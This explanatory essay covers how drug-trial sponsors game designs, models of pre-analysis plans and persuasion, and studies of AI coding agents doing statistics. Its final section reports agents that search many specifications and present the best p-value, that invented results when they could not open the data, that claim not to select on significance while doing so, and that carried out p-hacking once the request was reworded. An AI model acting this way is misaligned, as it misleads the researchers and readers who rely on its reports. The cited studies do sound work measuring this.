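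A trial can start both groups on fair doses and still favour one drug through its rules for changing them. Olivier, Haslam and Prasad (2022), in *Dose modification rules and availability of growth factor support*, examined 62 head-to-head trials behind US cancer drug approvals. They compared the rules for cutting doses after side effects and for giving growth factors, which help white blood cells recover during treatment. The rules favoured the new drug in 34 trials (55%) and the comparator in six (10%).

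In one of these trials, which compared two liver cancer drugs, doctors could reduce the dose a third time only for patients on the new drug, lenvatinib. Those patients received 88% of their planned dose, compared with 83% for patients on the older drug, sorafenib. Olivier and colleagues counted even small differences in the rules as imbalances and didn't test whether these changed any results. Drugs with different side effects may need different rules, so a protocol should explain why the rules differ.

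**Margin.** A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by more than a set amount, called the margin. This design is reasonable when the new treatment is cheaper or safer, and a small loss of benefit is therefore acceptable. If the margin is too wide, almost any treatment can pass.

Suppose that phone calls from nurses reduce admissions from 20 to 12 per 1,000 patients. The app company tests its app against the calls, with 1,000 patients in each arm and a margin of 15 extra admissions per 1,000. There are 15 admissions with the app and 12 with the calls. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 fewer admissions to 13 more, and because 13 is below 15, the company can announce that the app is "no worse" than a nurse. But the calls prevent only 8 admissions per 1,000, so an app that is worse than nothing could pass. An app with no effect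 would pass in about one trial in four. With a margin of 4, half the benefit of the calls, the company's app would have failed.

Margins in real trials can also be generous. Heres and colleagues criticise two antipsychotic trials that counted a drug as equivalent if it had just over 60% of its competitor's effect. Flacco and colleagues found that 55 of the 57 industry-funded non-inferiority or equivalence trials in their sample had favourable results.

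Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016) replied in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials* with their own set of 175 comparisons, published between 1993 and 2009. The new treatment passed in 83% of them, with no important difference between industry and other funders. Noninferiority trials seem to be easy to pass whoever funds them, which makes them attractive to companies but doesn't prove bad faith. A new drug that closely resembles an old one should usually pass a fair test too. Soonawala and colleagues want protocols, registries and articles to state the margin and the reasons for using a noninferiority design.

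A **composite outcome** counts a patient as having an event if any of several things happens. "Any unplanned care contact" in the app trial is a composite. The app group had 30 fewer patients with such a contact, but admissions account for only eight of the 30. The other 22 come from patients whose most serious contact was an emergency visit or a call to a doctor.

The same thing happens with much more serious events. *EMPEROR-Preserved* tested the drug empagliflozin in about 6,000 people with heart failure, and its primary outcome combined cardiovascular death with hospital admission for heart failure. According to *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, 415 patients on the drug had one of these events, against 511 on placebo. Hospital admissions account for 93 of the 96-patient difference, partly because the analysis counts only each patient's first event. The risk of the composite outcome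 was 21% lower with the drug, but total cardiovascular deaths were only about 10% lower, at 219 against 244. Staying out of hospital is a benefit, but a reader who sees "death or hospitalisation" may think the drug prevents more deaths than it does.

*Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint* pooled 63 heart trials and found that procedures to reopen or bypass blocked arteries were the most common component of the composite endpoint and the one that treatment reduced most. They were also the least important to patients' health. In kidney trials, *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* (2026) links the distortion in composite outcomes to how common the events are, not to the number or type of components. Limiting a composite to two components therefore wouldn't be enough to fix it.

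Trialists have a good reason to combine outcomes into a composite. Deaths from heart disease have become less common, and according to *Unstable Angina as a Component of Primary Composite Endpoints*, a trial with a single main outcome would often have to be very large or very long. A template can keep the composite and add a row for each component, so readers can see which one produced the result.

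**Follow-up and population.** There are fewer counts of how often the choice of follow-up length or patients skews results, but it is clear how each can do so. Some antipsychotics must be increased slowly to the full dose. A trial that ends after a few weeks may measure their effects before they have had time to work, which favors a rival drug that starts at full dose. In other trials, only patients who improved in the first eight weeks entered the next phase, which lasted up to a year, so the later results described people who had already done well.

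Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several of its competitors arrived. A trial that admits patients who have already taken risperidone without benefit gives the newer drug an advantage. Heres and colleagues found that reports seldom stated whether the trial had excluded such patients.

Oostrom describes two studies of the herbal remedy St John's wort. A 1996 review without company sponsorship concluded that it worked better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. A later trial backed by Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, concluded that it didn't work for major depression. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's keenest supporters didn't recommend it for such patients. Both conclusions could be true, and a reader would need the eligibility criteria to see why.

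If a registry entry is vague, the company can wait for the results before choosing its analysis. Heres and colleagues describe a sponsored trial with missing data from patients who dropped out. The drugs didn't differ significantly when the analysts filled each gap with the patient's last score, but they did among the patients who still had scores, so the report highlighted those patients. An entry that didn't specify how to treat missing data would be consistent with either analysis. A registry could reject such an entry just for being incomplete, but its staff would need medical knowledge to spot a weak comparator.

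### Whether registration made design-stage gaming worse

If registration makes it harder to choose among results, it plausibly gives a company more reason to choose a favourable design, but nobody has shown that this happened. The medical journals began to require registration in 2005, after sponsors had designed the antipsychotic trials that Heres and colleagues reviewed, so the requirement can't have caused the flaws in those designs. To show that registration made designs worse, researchers would need to measure the same design choices before and after the requirement, preferably also in trials that it didn't cover.

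The Chinese cancer study can't compare trials from before and after registration became mandatory, because China had required it since 2013 and the sample begins in 2016. The share of trials with a weak control was 15% in 2016, stayed between 7% and 12% for the next four years, and rose to 20% in 2021. The differences between years weren't statistically significant. Part of the rise may also come from the method, since Zhang and colleagues accepted a control if a later guideline recommended it, and there had been the least time for such guidelines to appear after the newest trials.

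Two studies cover trials from before and after 2005. Soonawala and colleagues found no clear trend in the gap between industry-funded and other non-inferiority trials, though industry and academic researchers could both have moved towards easier designs. Oostrom found that a maker's involvement gave its drug an advantage of 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 afterwards. If companies had made up for the freedom they lost by adjusting doses or selecting patients, the advantage should have stayed the same.

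That is the best evidence against the idea that registration only moved the gaming elsewhere, but transparency rules and habits were changing at the same time, and only 12% of the sample was ever registered. The method also compares only trials of the same pair of drugs, so it wouldn't detect a company that responded by picking a weaker rival drug.

Trials registered on time also tend to look better in other ways. Decker and Ottaviani found that registered trials were more likely to have blinding, independent data monitoring committees, and lead investigators who weren't on the sponsor's payroll. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective registration was associated with a reduced risk of bias*, found fewer signs of bias in trials registered beforehand. Neither result suggests that sponsors compensate for registering by running sloppier trials. But standard bias checks cover matters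 like randomisation and missing data, and a trial with a poor comparator can pass them all.

Decker and Ottaviani's main test for p-hacking has the same limitation, because an unfair comparison that is analyzed fairly doesn't produce a pile-up of results just past the significance threshold. They also left out non-inferiority trials, where a generous margin would matter most.

### Giving the choice to someone else

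One remedy is for a field to agree on a core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure and report. Patients, clinicians and researchers usually choose the outcomes through several rounds of voting. The COMET Initiative (Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials), launched in 2010, promotes these sets and keeps a public database of them.

A core set helps only if trialists use it. With one, the app company would find it harder to leave out admissions but could still make unplanned contacts its primary outcome. Most sets also leave open the comparator, the dose and the margin, and many don't specify which questionnaire to use. Whoever picks the people who vote on a set has a lot of influence over it. A panel of specialists may favour laboratory measures over what matters to patients, and companies can push for outcomes that their products improve.

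Regulators can go further, because they decide whether a drug reaches the market. In the United States, a company can ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment, in which the agency reviews a planned trial and can agree in writing that the design is adequate. But according to The Cancer Letter's *Oncologists, advocates, FDA call for an end to MTD* (2022), the agency has no explicit authority to make companies find the best dose before a drug goes on sale. It relies on guidance and requests, although it can act when a badly chosen dose causes harm.

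Regulators also accept outcomes that a patient might not choose. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of 385 US cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints, such as tumour shrinkage, which stand in for longer or better life. Approvals based on trials with no comparison group were becoming more common. Such trials can be justified, especially for rare cancers, but a regulator's approval of a design doesn't guarantee a demanding test. Drug companies' fees also pay for much of the FDA's work on medicines, so critics have a reason to worry about its independence.

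Ethics committees already review protocols independently, but in the Chinese data they had approved all 453 trials, including the 60 with weak controls. Only 8% of the international trials had a weak control, compared with 20% of those that recruited only in China. Having to satisfy reviewers in several countries may help. However, Zhang and colleagues also accepted controls in international trials if US regulators had approved them, which would make those trials look somewhat better. In November 2021 China's drug regulator advised companies to choose controls that reflect the best current treatment, but this came too late for the study to test whether the advice worked.

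Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor to set the dose of its own drug. The competitor knows the drug best and wants it to do well, so it has a strong reason to object to an unfair schedule, though it might also ask for too high a dose. Outside experts could set the dose instead, if the report names them. Flacco and colleagues want non-profit bodies to control more of the large comparative trials. This would remove the company's motive, but the trials would still need money and expertise. In the antipsychotic review, the trials without company funding had 9 to 113 patients per group, and many such trials are too small to detect a real difference between two drugs.

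## What theory says a fixed plan can and cannot guarantee

Plans often fail in practice because nobody checks them. Economists have used mathematical models to work out what plans could achieve if people did check them, assuming that nobody falsifies a number and that whoever acts on the report knows the rules and applies them. Even under these conditions, a plan prevents only some ways of misleading people.

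### When the reader can't tell what is missing

*Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) models an analyst who reports results to a decision-maker, such as a drug regulator, a journal editor or an ordinary reader. The analyst always wants a favorable decision and can omit results but not falsify them. The decision-maker doesn't know whether a missing result ever existed, since experiments fall through and hospitals lose records. A decision-maker who knew exactly which results existed could refuse every incomplete report. Kasy and Spiess note that the hidden results could be tests, estimates, subgroups or outcomes, and their worked example uses two sites.

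Suppose the app company may have trial data from two cities, A and B. The regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that the company has data from city A and a 50% chance that it has data from city B. Each city's result is a z-score, and the regulator approves the app if the score is above 1.645, a one-sided test that a useless app would pass 5% of the time. To combine the two cities' scores, the regulator adds them and divides by √2, which puts the total back on the same scale.

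The company gets 1.8 in city A and −0.3 in city B. The combined result is 1.06, which fails, but city A passes by itself, so the company reports only city A.

The regulator could respond with any of four rules. The table shows how often each would approve a useless app and a useful one, whose true effect is two standard errors in each city.

| Regulator's rule | Approves the useless app | Approves the useful app |
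|---|---|---|
| Take whatever arrives at face value | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require both cities, and test them together | 2.3% | 40% |
| Count only city A | 4.5% | 57% |
| Count the cities the company named in advance | 4.8% | 72% |

The first rule gives a company with data from both cities three chances to pass: city A, city B or the two together. The company's false positive rate is therefore about 11%, not 5%. Kasy and Spiess find that the rate is close to 50% with ten sites.

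The second rule stops this, but both cities have data only 45% of the time, so even an excellent app would usually fail. With ten cities, all ten would have data only about 2% of the time. The third rule works better but ignores city B. A more complicated rule could do somewhat better, but no rule that the regulator sets alone can match the fourth.

Under the fourth rule, before the company sees any results, it files a plan naming the cities with data. The regulator tests exactly those cities together and refuses the app if one is missing. The company has no reason to lie in the plan. If it named both cities when only A had data, it would certainly fail. If it named only A when both had data, its chance of getting the useful app approved would fall from 88% to 64%. It wants to drop city B only after seeing the −0.3.

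Kasy and Spiess prove a general version of this. Without a plan, a decision rule works only if reporting an extra result never lowers the analyst's chance of a favorable decision, because otherwise the analyst will leave that result out. This excludes many sensible rules, including any that averages all the results. The decision-maker also can't use what the analyst knew beforehand, such as which sites had data.

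With a plan, the rules still can't let an extra result hurt the analyst, but this only has to hold among reports filed under the same plan. The regulator can therefore treat the same 1.8 from city A in two ways, approving the app if the plan named only city A and refusing it if the plan named both. The rules must also ensure that an analyst can't expect to gain by filing a plan that misstates what the analyst knows.

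Kasy and Spiess also work out the best rule for hypothesis tests. The analyst chooses any test that would keep the false positive rate at 5% if every result were reported. The decision-maker then treats each unreported result as the worst case for the analyst.

The regulator doesn't always have to refuse when a result is left blank. If the plan combines the results from the two cities, the regulator has to refuse, because the missing result from city B could have been terrible. But the company could have chosen a plan that passes if either city scores above 1.96, a bar set higher to make up for having two chances. Under that plan, a score of 2.1 in city A is enough, whatever happened in city B.

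Under the worst-case rule, presenters who expect a strict reading of blanks have a reason to promise less, because promised data may never arrive. Kasy and Spiess illustrate this with an example based on a real experiment that tested ways of getting people to press buttons. If the analyst is sure that two of the treatments will go ahead, the best plan has a 52% chance of detecting an effect. If one has a 50% chance of going ahead and the other 70%, this falls to 32%. The best plan of a simpler kind then has a 26% chance, and it leaves out the less certain treatment.

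The model leaves out the work of writing a plan, reviewers who ask for more results, and the analyst's reputation. It also assumes that the decision-maker will carry out the threat to refuse, but the journals in the COMPare study mostly didn't.

Kasy and Spiess also prove that if the analyst and the decision-maker want the same thing, they don't need a plan. Their model therefore fits a company facing a regulator better than it fits a psychologist who unknowingly drops participants whose data are inconvenient. Kasy and Spiess mention that a plan might also protect people from later temptations, but they don't model this.

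### When the persuader designs the test

The app company's plan can stop it from hiding city B, but the company still designed both trials. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study this kind of power over trial design in *Bayesian Persuasion*, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

A prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to make the right decision and convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, tells the judge the method, and must report the full result.

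| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct decisions by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One that reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. If the investigation incriminated one more innocent person, the chance would fall below 50% and the judge would acquit everyone.

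The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it, but still convicts 60% of defendants and is right no more often than without an investigation.

The prosecutor gets these convictions only by being bound to report honestly. Without that duty, the prosecutor would always report guilt, the judge would ignore the reports, and nobody would be convicted. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader never does better without this kind of commitment. They give trial registration as an especially clear real example.

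Their result holds even if the prosecutor may withhold findings, as long as the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the prosecutor does report. In Kasy and Spiess's model, the analyst can hide results because the decision-maker doesn't know which ones exist. A good registry entry prevents this by showing which results should exist, but the presenter still designs the test.

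The 60% conviction rate assumes that the prosecutor can choose the investigation's error rate. If someone else required that the investigation incriminate no more than 5% of innocent defendants, the prosecutor would get 33.5 convictions per 100 defendants, 30 of them correct. Drug regulators set a similar limit on false positives, although a sponsor can still choose a weak comparator or a dose that favors its drug.

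The prosecutor also has to know what share of defendants are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all used the best strategy, half of those convicted were guilty, so only 20% of defendants are. Out of every 100 defendants, an investigation designed for a 30% guilt rate would incriminate 20 guilty people and about 34 innocent ones, and the judge would acquit them all.

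The judge could respond by promising to acquit unless the investigation leaves no doubt of guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that such a threat can force the persuader to reveal everything, if the judge can commit to it. But the judge would then have to acquit even a defendant who was 95% likely to be guilty.

An interested party sometimes prefers a fully informative study. In another example, a lobbyist commissions a study to influence a politician. The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals everything if their preferred policy changes with the facts by more than half as much as the policy that would be best for society, and does best commissioning no study if it changes by less than half as much. This is true however extreme the lobbyist's position is. Funding from an interested party therefore doesn't by itself show that a study was designed to obscure the truth.

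### When one missing number is enough

A presenter who can't choose the study may still be able to choose which table to show. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal 2026) models a researcher who discloses true figures about a whole population, so there is no sampling error. A policymaker then finds the worst result consistent with those figures for each treatment and picks the treatment whose worst result is best.

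Rosenthal's example is easier to follow with 1,000 patients and invented labels for the two groups. Doctors decided whom to treat, but among equally ill patients, their choice was unrelated to how well the patients would do.

| | Severe illness | Mild illness | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, recovered | 0 of 400 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Treated, recovered | 0 of 100 | 100 of 400 | 100 of 500 (20%) |

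Half of the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. If nobody got the treatment, none of the severe cases and half of the mild ones would recover, for an average recovery rate of 0.25. If everybody got it, still none of the severe cases and only a quarter of the mild ones would recover, for an average of 0.125. The treatment does harm, and a policymaker with the full table would reject it. It looks good in the last column only because doctors gave it mainly to mildly ill patients.

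If the researcher publishes only the last column, the policymaker knows that doctors may have favoured some patients but not which ones. If no one is treated, the worst case is that only the 50 untreated patients who recovered would recover, a recovery rate of 0.05 among the 1,000 patients. If everyone is treated, the worst case is that only the 100 treated patients who recovered would recover, a rate of 0.10. The policymaker therefore chooses the harmful treatment, even though every number in the table is correct.

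Rosenthal proves that this is possible in every treatment-effects model. Such a model has two or more treatments, a numerical outcome, and recorded characteristics that account for who got which treatment. Whatever the full data show, some true disclosure will make the policymaker choose whichever treatment the researcher prefers. The researcher never has to hide more than one independent number. The example has eight counts, for patients who did and didn't recover in each of the four groups. Once you know the total, seven are independent, so the researcher can hide one and disclose the other six.

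For example, the researcher could publish everything except how many of the 100 untreated patients with mild illness recovered. The policymaker then knows that treating everyone gives 0.125, while treating no one could give as little as 0, so they choose treatment. The tactic works even if the policymaker knows how patients were assigned, as in a randomised trial. Knowing the researcher's motives needn't help either, because the researcher can choose a disclosure that would have served those motives equally well in every situation consistent with it.

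Kasy and Spiess recommend worst-case assumptions about missing results, while Rosenthal shows that such assumptions can lead to a bad choice. They differ in whom a missing result counts against. Kasy and Spiess would fill in the value most damaging to the presenter's claim. Here, that means assuming that all 100 untreated patients with mild illness recovered, so leaving everyone untreated would give 0.5 and the claim for the treatment fails. Rosenthal's policymaker works out the worst case for each treatment separately, so a missing result in the untreated row counts against leaving patients untreated. A rule about missing results therefore has to specify that they count against the presenter.

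The researcher has this much power only if every option has the same worst possible result. In the example, recovery could be zero with or without treatment. But suppose the treatment also had a known drawback, which the policymaker considered as bad as losing 0.2 in recovery. Its true value would be 0.125 − 0.2, or −0.075. Leaving patients untreated could never be worse than 0, so no disclosure could make the policymaker choose the treatment.

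The result also depends on the form the policymaker's caution takes. A cautious policymaker could instead minimise maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the outcome you got and the best you could have had. Rosenthal shows that the researcher can still manipulate such a policymaker if they have to pick one treatment for everybody. A policymaker willing to choose by lottery is safer. Treating everyone has a maximum regret of 1, because treatment might cure nobody when leaving patients untreated would have cured them all. Deciding by coin toss limits the maximum regret to 0.5, whatever the researcher hides, so the researcher can't get this policymaker to choose the treatment with certainty.

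The policymaker could also fix the decision rule in advance. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) proposes a "normative pre-analysis plan", which sets out the policies under consideration, the goal, the estimation method and the rule for choosing a policy. This stops anyone from changing the rule after seeing the estimates, but Rosenthal's researcher can exploit a rule that everybody knew from the start. The policymaker also needs a table shell that requires results by severity, designed by someone other than the researcher.

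### When a plan is worth its cost

Kasy and Spiess assume that plans cost nothing. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, add costs and ask what a journal should do. The journal wants to publish results that would change what its readers do, but readers have limited attention. Researchers want to get published, and they won't run a study if the chance of publication is too low to justify the expense.

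If a journal publishes every result above a cutoff, researchers who fall just short will nudge their results over it. The journal could remove the temptation by publishing some near misses at random, with better odds for results closer to the cutoff, but it would then publish many dull findings. Jagadeesan and Viviano show that the best policy is to do this and also raise the cutoff. Some researchers will still exaggerate, but their results would have deserved publication under the old cutoff, so readers lose little.

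The next comparison is between an experiment that follows a plan and an observational study whose author can exaggerate. If the experiment is cheap enough that researchers would run it for the normal chance of publication, the journal should insist on the plan. If it is very expensive, researchers will run it only if the journal promises to publish more dull results. At some level of expense, publishing those results harms readers more than the exaggeration would.

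That point depends on how much exaggerating harms the researcher. If shifting a result by one unit harms them twice as much as publication benefits them, for example by damaging their reputation, they will never shift it by more than half a unit. The model measures readers' losses in squared errors, so the journal should accept the observational study if encouraging the experiment would add more than 0.5², or 0.25, to those losses. If exaggerating does the researcher almost no harm, this limit becomes very large, and the case for a plan is much stronger.

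This argument against plans is weaker than it may seem, because the cost is for the whole experiment, not just the plan. The model also assumes that the observational study is free and that readers take published results at face value. For a company already running a trial, a plan adds little cost, so the journal should require one. An economist choosing between a five-year experiment and existing government records is closer to the expensive case.

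### Whether a blocked presenter finds another way

A common objection to all such rules is that clever people will get around them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a version of this argument for AI systems in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If a system searches for the best way to reach a goal and you forbid the way it found, it will tend to choose the most similar way you forgot to forbid.

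In Yudkowsky's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When the programmers forbid heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they forbid it to administer any drug, it decides to pay humans to do so. A company that can't switch outcomes after a trial might similarly register a vaguer outcome or choose a weaker comparator.

The argument depends on three conditions: the system chooses actions for their results or searches in some similar way, there are too many options for anyone to list all the close substitutes, and the people making the rules can't specify exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because the board has only nine squares. If you forbid the centre, you can check that no other square does the same job. Yudkowsky concludes that listing what a system may do is safer than continually adding to a list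 of forbidden actions.

Kasy and Spiess's model has a fixed list of possible results, and the plan names the ones that count. If the decision-maker enforces the plan, the analyst has no way left to hide a bad result. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that every rule is futile, at least for choices that people can list in advance.

Rosenthal's theorem is the best support for the argument, because it shows that a researcher who discloses six numbers out of seven can still get the wrong treatment chosen. This works only if the researcher knows the full data before choosing which number to hide. If someone else had decided which number to leave out before the results came in, the omission would help the researcher only by luck.

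Kamenica and Gentzkow show that someone who cannot lie can still gain a great deal by choosing the test. They don't show that a ban on lying drives people to design worse tests, and their prosecutor's investigation doesn't much resemble a lie. Their model does contain a danger that Yudkowsky's argument misses. Losing an option normally leaves the person choosing no better off, but the prosecutor gains from losing the option to lie because the judge starts to believe the reports. In the same way, preregistration could make a badly designed trial more persuasive.

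None of these models shows how often presenters switch from one trick to another. In Jagadeesan and Viviano's model, researchers stop exaggerating once it would hurt them more than it helps, so a rule can reduce total distortion even if it leaves other tricks available. This fits Oostrom's finding that drug makers' advantage in trials of their own products shrank after 2005, though other things also changed then.

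In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of the argument but doubted that reasonable people would build a system that maximises the wrong goal and then patch it with penalties. He argued that it would be better not to build such a system. Kasy and Spiess's proof about shared interests supports a similar conclusion, since an analyst who shares the decision-maker's goals has no reason to hide anything.

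## How AI systems search and report when they analyse data

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code by itself. A researcher gives it the data from a trial and a question. The agent looks through the data, tries some models, revises them and writes up a result. In a survey from early 2026, 20% of quantitative social scientists, including 39% of economists, regularly used such agents.

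A coding agent has no financial stake in the results and no career to protect, so it lacks the usual motives for misleading people. But the person who writes the prompt may have them, and the agent's reports depend a good deal on whether the prompt is a neutral question, a request for something interesting or an order to find support for a claim.

### When the question is neutral

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code (running Anthropic's Opus 4.7) and Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.5) on whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already studied this question with the same survey data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, from the research design to the written conclusion, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs.

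When given a neutral prompt, the agents reached much the same answers as people had. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20, compared with 8 of 72 human teams. Most estimates were too close to zero to count as an effect in either direction. But the agents could search the web, and the original study had found no effect, so that result may have influenced their answers.

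Each agent also wrote a research plan. Alizadeh and colleagues multiplied the number of outcomes in the plan by the number of ways of measuring immigration to get the number of specifications it implied, then counted the specifications the agent actually ran.

| | Planned, on average | Run, on average | Fewest and most run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 9.8 | 15.9 | 1 and 54 |
| Claude Code | 20.3 | 52.9 | 14 and 107 |
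| Codex | 18.6 | 17.9 | 2 and 58 |

Codex ran about as many specifications as it planned on average, but individual runs varied widely. Three stopped after two specifications, and another ran 58. Every Claude Code run exceeded its plan, with 2.6 times as many specifications as planned on average. Some of that excess is legitimate, because the planned count leaves out robustness checks. In 90% of its plans, Claude Code said it would refit the model with each country left out in turn. But a reader who gets 53 estimates still needs to know which one was meant to answer the question. The agents also had the data when they wrote their plans, and nobody required them to follow those plans.

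A tighter assignment doesn't remove the variation. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. They used two Claude models and two Qwen models on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI help slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have more consistent political views. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303.

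Among the runs that passed, analysts with the same data and hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions. They chose different control variables, regression methods, and ways of calculating uncertainty and combining survey years. A template that fixes only the quantity to be estimated would leave all these choices to the agent.

In early pilot runs, a technical fault kept some analysts from opening the data files, and they wrote confident reports with invented results. This differs from misdirection because the numbers are false. A fixed table does not protect against it, since an agent can fill every cell with an invented number. The auditor could catch such cases because it had a record of what each analyst had run.

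Agents can also summarise honest work in a misleading way. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a researcher who signs as Jessica describes asking Claude Code, with very little guidance, to reproduce one of Jessica's own papers and vary the main analytic decisions. The agent reported the percentage of specifications in which the result was significant. The denominator has no clear meaning, because specifications aren't a random sample of anything. If 10 of 20 specifications are significant, adding 20 near-copies of a significant one raises the share from 50% to 75% without adding any evidence.

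Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). This count covers integrity defects in general, so the rate of selective reporting could be much lower.

### When the user wants a finding

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, November 2026) describes how AI agents analysed data from simulated trials of an employment programme that has no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, with half of those at each site randomly assigned to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as employment, debt and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The agent got a description of the data and the general type of regression to use, but it chose the outcome, the time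 point, the participants to include and the exact model.

Each agent was asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study and invited to explore the data. An agent that picked one outcome without looking at the data would have reported a significant result about 5% of the time. The four frontier agents in the test reported one between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

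The formula for independent tests, 1 − 0.95ᵏ, shows roughly how much searching these rates represent. Reporting the best of about 15 tests would produce a rate of 54%, while 88% would take about 41 tests and 98% about 76. The trials had only 18 combinations of outcome and time point, which could produce about 60% if they were independent, so the agents with the highest rates almost certainly also searched through subgroups or alternative models.

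These results were partly prompted, because anyone who asks for a compelling finding is asking the agent to find something. A human assistant might also bring back the most striking pattern in the data, and that pattern could be a reasonable starting point for another study. But the p-value reported with it has its usual meaning only if the agent would have reported the same analysis whatever the result.

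The agents often seemed to know this, and some corrected their p-values for multiple testing. The corrections didn't solve the problem, because the agents had used the data to decide which tests to correct for. Suppose an agent looks over 20 unrelated outcomes, shortlists the five that look best and applies the Bonferroni correction for five tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.01. The best of the 20 is always on the shortlist, so the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, instead of the intended 5%. The report could still truthfully call the result significant after correction for five tests.

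An agent can distort p-values without searching for significant results. In another example from Gunsilius and colleagues, the chance of reporting an analysis is one minus its p-value, so an analysis with a p-value of 0.03 is reported 97% of the time and one with 0.60 is reported 40% of the time. Although this preference is mild and has no cutoff, 9.75% of the reported results would be significant if there were no effect, almost twice the proper rate of 5%.

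Gunsilius and colleagues measured this preference in real agents by rerunning them on random parts of a dataset and recording how often they chose the same analysis again. They used data from a famous 1994 study of minimum wages and asked the agents for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its original analysis when that analysis looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis, so its p-value needed no adjustment.

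With the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it still chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it didn't select results based on their significance is therefore poor evidence.

An AI agent can run many tests in response to a casual request. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Claude Code whether there were any interesting patterns in a dataset about 100 people. The agent tested every pair of variables and reported the strongest significant link, which was that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). A dataset with ten variables has 45 pairs, and if none were related, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 58%. The agent disclosed that it had tried every pair, but someone who needs an agent to analyse the data may not know to discount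 the p-value accordingly.

### When the user says what to find

A user can put mild pressure on an agent by stating a belief. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their experiment with a prompt that cast the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimates barely changed. Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 5 out of 20 cases, up from 2, and Codex in 4, up from 3, but these increases could easily be chance. Among the human teams, those opposed to immigration had found slightly more negative effects than neutral teams, so on this test the agents' estimates were harder to sway than people's.

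Bertran and colleagues tried five framings, which they call personas. The first described the hypothesis as implausible, the second neutrally and the third as plausible. The fourth asked the analyst to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis while staying within normal practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the first and fifth personas by 34 percentage points for the question about television news and by 66 points for the one about programmers.

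These gaps remained after the AI auditor had removed the worst analyses. The auditor rejected 53% and 57% of the runs under the two confirmation-seeking personas, compared with 21% to 23% under the others. It therefore caught a lot of bad practice, but an agent told to seek confirmation could still find analyses that passed the audit and gave the desired answer. The models in this experiment, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now several generations old. Gunsilius and colleagues report that the latest models seem to resist steering by persona, though their own results show that a request for a finding still steers them.

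AI agents sometimes refuse an openly dishonest request but comply when it is reworded. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using four published papers that had found no effect. According to the documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying p-hacking, both agents refused when the prompt asked outright for significant results, and called it misconduct. When the prompt instead asked for an "upper-bound" estimate, to be found by exploring alternatives and reporting the most significant one, both complied and wrote programs that looped through the possible specifications and ranked them by significance.

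The second request sounds like a technical exercise, and an agent could fulfil it honestly by reporting the largest estimate it found, labelling it as the result of a search and explaining that the p-value can't be interpreted in the usual way. But a company that wanted only the number could leave out the label, so a refusal that depends on the wording of the request protects readers only from users who phrase their requests carelessly.

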